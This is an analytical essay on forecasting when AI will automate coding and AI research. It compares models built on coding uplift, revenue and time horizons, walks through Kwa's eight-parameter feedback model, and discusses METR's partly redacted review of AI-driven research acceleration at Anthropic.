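Kokotajlo had written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. By August 2026 the group thought it had enough data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. The model now estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in each of the three ways and combines the estimates using weights that each author chooses.

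All three authors give uplift the most weight. Its main advantage is that forecasters have a fairly good idea of what value corresponds to an Automated Coder, whereas nobody does for revenue or the time horizon. The authors also think that uplift minus 1 is closer to a power of effective compute than the time horizon is, so the forecast depends less on how far the curve bends. They concede that the time horizon is easier to measure.

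The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder.

1. Uplift minus 1 is 1 now and must reach 19.
2. This takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings.
3. At 5 months each, they take 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

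Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

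The threshold of 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo used a lower threshold because AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people, which the full model ignores. The choice of threshold moves the date by less than four months, while the present uplift can move it by more than two and a half years.

The other values in the table come from the evidence that Kokotajlo weighed. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026.

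The growth rate of uplift also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

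Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and these two are not quite comparable. The first gives the median answer of 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second gives a geometric mean. Kokotajlo expects the staff to exaggerate, but argues that the estimated growth rate is still accurate as long as the exaggeration has not been growing. That may be too generous, because programmers in an earlier METR experiment believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much.

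Controlled experiments have since become harder to run, because developers no longer want to work without AI. In a July note, Kwa (2026) instead estimated uplift from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The estimate hardly changes if the two kinds of work substitute for each other more or less easily than this function assumes.

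The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. Kwa settled on about 2.5 after allowing for AI helping most with low-stakes code. His central guess, from scanty data, is that AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose, which would lower the estimate to about 2. People may also be using AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

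Kwa's figure measures something different from Kokotajlo's. In the Cobb–Douglas version of Kwa's calculation, coding itself speeds up by a factor of 8, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 2.8, and AI research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.8, since it also depends on compute. Putting a present coding uplift of 8 into Kokotajlo's formula would bring the Automated Coder forward to March 2027. Kwa's doubts about the value of the extra code are good reasons not to use 8, but they also show how much people could disagree about the present uplift.

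In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 105 per cent, so that AI can eventually do all of them. The forecaster enters the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI can replace all the coders. Uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially, but its doublings speed up near that point.

### Revenue as an anchor

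Revenue is easier to observe than uplift. In December 2025 the group made a simple extrapolation of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031.

The August model ties the leading company's revenue to capability instead of the date. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the two trends imply tenfold growth a year, which matches Anthropic's recent growth. The model assumes this growth will slow and uses 5- to 7-fold as the current annual rate. Linking revenue to the index lets the forecast respond to a chip shortage or faster research, which extrapolation by date cannot do.

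The main weakness is the revenue threshold, because it is unclear what revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder. If revenue grows 6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the predicted date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, neither of which measures ability.

### Whether three anchors are three pieces of evidence

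The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and he was struck that the methods agreed "independently". This made him slightly more confident.

Lifland, however, had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. The authors also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. In two places, they chose a slower rate than their data implied. The corrected surveys gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo used 5. Revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and they used 5- to 7-fold. Both choices are defensible, but the faster uplift rate would have moved the simple forecast six months earlier, to November 2027. Judging that a trend looks too fast involves comparing it with other beliefs about when AI will arrive, and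 the same beliefs influenced the time-horizon parameters.

All three methods also use the same projections of chips, staff and algorithmic progress. Each method only sets the effective compute for the milestone, and the projections then convert it into a date. If the projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and have seen mostly the same data, yet their April medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. In August a reader pointed out that their forecasts had not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If one person's forecasts from three methods agree more closely than two people's forecasts from the same method, the agreement probably reflects that person's judgement at least as much as the trends.

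Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which compares events with *AI 2027*. The group estimated in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. This pace is an average, which can hide large differences between measures. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to an earlier grading of 65 per cent because uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. The group replied that revenue, which had been at 80 per cent, had since overtaken the scenario. Naam argues that the scenario also overstates progress on real work, since OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies.

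The model's most direct test so far came less than three months after the August update. In early November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's report that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4 per cent. If METR's estimate is right, the model had badly underestimated the effect of AI on research, and the three methods all relied on it, although they had agreed with each other.

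*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been the end of 2028. Among the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from mid-2027 for research taste to mid-2028 for staff's own reports of uplift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

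Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why forecasters should react so strongly to a few new data points when AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In February 2026, before these revisions, Kwa had already built a model without the time horizon. He thought the horizon too poorly defined to settle whether its doublings get easier, and expected rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter limits. The work took him about 15 hours. The model has two equations. With his symbol for algorithmic efficiency replaced by A, they are

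dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v × (ln(A × C) − ln M)))

The first is the research production law with two inputs, human labour L and compute C. The fraction f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets more human labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that they never hold up the work. Research labour therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is Amdahl's law. Automating 50 per cent of the tasks gives a factor of 2, and 99 per cent gives 100.

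The second equation is a logistic curve relating automation to effective compute. M is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and Kwa usually quotes 1/v instead. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50 to 73 per cent. Unlike the AI Futures Model's curve, this one never reaches 100 per cent.

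Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from conversations:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of A in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to labour and compute together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
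| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

The first year can be worked out by hand. The midpoints of the ranges are f = 0.375, 1/v = 2.85, α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65.

1. During 2026, C grows 2.6-fold and A about 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.
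2. The log-odds of f rise by ln 13/2.85, or 0.90, from −0.51 to 0.39. AI now automates 60 per cent of tasks.
3. Human labour doubles, and it concentrates on 40 per cent of the tasks instead of 62.5. Each remaining task gets 3.1 times as much.
4. The growth rate of A changes by a factor of 3.1^0.21 × 2.6^0.69 × 5^(−0.65), which is 1.27 × 1.93 × 0.35, or 0.86.
5. The old growth rate was ln 5, or 1.61. The new one is 1.39, so A is now growing about 4-fold a year.

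Algorithmic progress slows slightly during the year because new ideas have become harder to find, even though AI has taken over many more tasks. If f had stayed at 0.375, progress would have slowed to 3.5-fold a year. At these values, the growth of compute contributes more than automation. If the calculation is repeated in shorter steps, f passes 99 per cent around the start of 2033.

Kwa drew all the uncertain values at random from their ranges and ran the model many times. The median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research was late 2032, although he gives mid-2032 in one passage of his note. In most runs, algorithmic efficiency was between 1,000 and 10 million times higher by 2035, and research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher.

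The date was most sensitive to β and 1/v. With the middle value of f, reaching 99 per cent takes about 2,000 times more effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about 2 billion times more if 1/v is 4.2. In Kwa's runs, setting β to 0.9 still gave a median of 2034. Only a high β combined with a high 1/v moved the date beyond 2036. Labour's share of research had little effect, because automation increases effective labour while companies buy more compute, so progress continues whether labour or compute matters more.

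Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay the date. The model has no full automation and no improvement in research taste beyond coding and planning, and one kind of task cannot make up for a lack of another. Combining labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function has the opposite effect, because the AI Futures Model treats them as slightly harder to substitute, which slows progress. The simpler model still gave a date close to Lifland's median at the time, so Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, the two models share their production law and some of their estimates, and Kwa's does not cover what happens after AI takes over research.

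He would have liked to backtest the model but considers this infeasible, because its main effect is the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. A backtest on earlier years would mostly check how well compute and staff explain algorithmic progress, and those two inputs grew together in that period.

Kwa's July estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, gives a rough check on his February model, where it corresponds to f = 0.6. On the model's middle path, f reaches 0.6 around the start of 2027, but the estimate uses Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026. If f had begun at 0.5, the top of his range, it would have been close to 0.6 by May. The estimate is at the fast end of what Kwa expected, but it covers only one company and relies on counts of lines of code, so it cannot show that his range was wrong.

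## METR's review of acceleration at Anthropic

A feedback model requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders have had to infer this from surveys and counts of merged code because companies keep their better data private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the first outside review to use a company's internal data to estimate it.

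METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and its own analyses of how much AI helps its researchers. The process also included about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

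Anthropic also had the right to redact the public version of METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore check some of the benchmark analysis, but hardly any of the reasoning that attributes the speed-up to AI.

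### The measured speed-up

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope was about 15. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

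METR's overall estimate, which also takes account of the redacted evidence, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate of two, though they disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### Break dates and unreleased models

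Any such ratio depends on the date the analyst chooses for the change in slope. When Anthropic compared growth rates for Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, the index had grown 1.86 times as fast after one break date as before it, and 4.28 times as fast for another date.

The closer the break is to an unusually good model, the more that model determines the new slope. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above that trend. If the analyst puts the break a year before the model, the new slope is 15 + 5 = 20 points a year, or 1.3 times the old one. If the break is three months before the model, the new slope is 15 + 5/0.25 = 35 points a year, or 2.3 times the old one.

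In the spring, when Mythos Preview was the newest data point, forecasters disagreed about whether progress had accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought an acceleration driven by Anthropic was possible but that it was too early to tell. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, while outside analysts thought it was on trend. A reader told Todd that both judgements were based on the same Anthropic scores.

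Later models reduced the dependence on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still claim that Mythos was a single step up and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that claim hard to defend.

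However, a step and a steeper slope can occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used an AI system to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69.

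| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, two break dates | 1.86 and 4.28 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump, then new slope after ten weeks | 1.69 |

Over the next two years, a slope 1.63 times the old one would add about 49 points and METR's slope about 57, a difference of about four months of progress. The old rate would add only 30, so whether the faster pace lasts matters much more than how the analyst draws the break.

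Public scores have since moved in the same direction. On Epoch AI's index, scores rose at a rate of about 27 points a year from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, although this rate is based on only two models. Fable 5.2 may be one of the unreleased models in METR's data, in which case the agreement is not independent evidence.

### Weak points of the index

Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the acceleration if progress on messier work has been slower. In METR's own November tests, models did poorly on work that depends on judgement, which gives some support to this concern. METR also lists evidence pointing the other way, including signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

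The baseline may also be too low, since METR gives reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be 1.6 times normal. In addition, the review covers only one company, and a company catching up with its rivals can speed up even if the field does not.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

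METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with high uncertainty, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Progress on the index is 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. Eighty per cent of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure that the AI Futures Project used to revise its forecasts.

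Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors) gives one argument for the figure, which is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted.

The research production law gives this argument some support. In the example from the first section, λ is 0.8, β is 1 and experiment compute quadruples every year. If a single event triples the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and research effort then grows as before, the growth rate falls back to 1.3 times its old value within a year, because new ideas become harder to find. But if β is 0.25, with the same initial growth rate, the growth rate is still twice its old value after a year. The argument also works only against one-off causes, because hiring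 or experiment compute that keeps growing faster would keep progress fast.

Tadepalli makes this objection about experiment compute, which METR's statement about training compute does not cover. His formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and experiment compute rise in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the rise on a logarithmic scale. That share of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent, consistent with his conclusion that AI accounts for less than half. AI may still have prompted Anthropic to buy the extra chips, but the distinction matters for forecasts because a company that could not get more chips would speed up less.

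Not all Anthropic researchers credit AI for the acceleration either. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the most important factor, and the other ranked it in the top two. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

### The help researchers would need

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

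1. Since training compute did not speed up, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If it had supplied half of the earlier growth, its growth rate must triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for causes other than AI.
2. Progress in efficiency depends on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas function, then making progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
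3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new rate. Cotra guesses that it is now about 10.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds this figure surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

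Running the first two steps backwards shows how much depends on these reports. An uplift of 12 speeds up efficiency progress by a factor of √12, or 3.5, and overall progress by 2.2. The uplift of 4 that staff reported in April speeds up overall progress by only 1.5, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter speeds it up by 1.3. All three overall figures would be lower after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. So if AI caused most of a doubling, and experiment compute did not grow faster, researchers must be getting far more help than outsiders estimated a few months earlier.

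Outsiders had good reasons for their lower estimates. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even the claimed fourfold gain very unlikely, if it meant that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli suspects, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough.

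### Anthropic's threshold and response

The estimate bears on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards for more capable models. The policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" it. The estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the factor could be above or below 2, and a baseline that is too slow would make the threshold look closer than it is.

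In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

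Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

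### Implications for forecasting models

Models that extend a steady trend clearly failed at Anthropic. Extending the company's index from October 2025 at the old rate would have given a value about 14 points too low a year later. Refitting the line does not solve the problem, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a gain of 20 to 45 points over the coming year. The choice of scale matters less here than in comparisons of distant models. If a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, doubling the slope halves the horizon's doubling time.

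Models driven by compute alone do little better. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the pace of progress can double only if research compute grows faster. Suppose training compute and experiment compute had both been growing fourfold a year, and training compute continued to do so. With their λ/β of 0.95, experiment compute would then have to grow about 70-fold a year to sustain the doubled pace. If λ is 0.8, a one-off jump in experiment compute to about four times its previous trend could double the pace for some months. Extra experiment compute may therefore explain part of the acceleration, but it is unlikely to sustain all of it without help from AI.

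Feedback models predicted the direction of the change, though the AI Futures Model gave a speed-up this large by November a probability of less than 4 per cent. The review does not measure r, the returns to software research, which determines whether progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year, but a single change of slope cannot show that it compounds, because a shift to a faster but steady pace could look the same after one year. dprkay guesses that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would be a sign of compounding if better data confirmed it.

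METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. It is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. The cost of running the AI assistants may also limit progress. dprkay cites OpenAI figures showing that daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 in mid-August. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before it becomes unaffordable.
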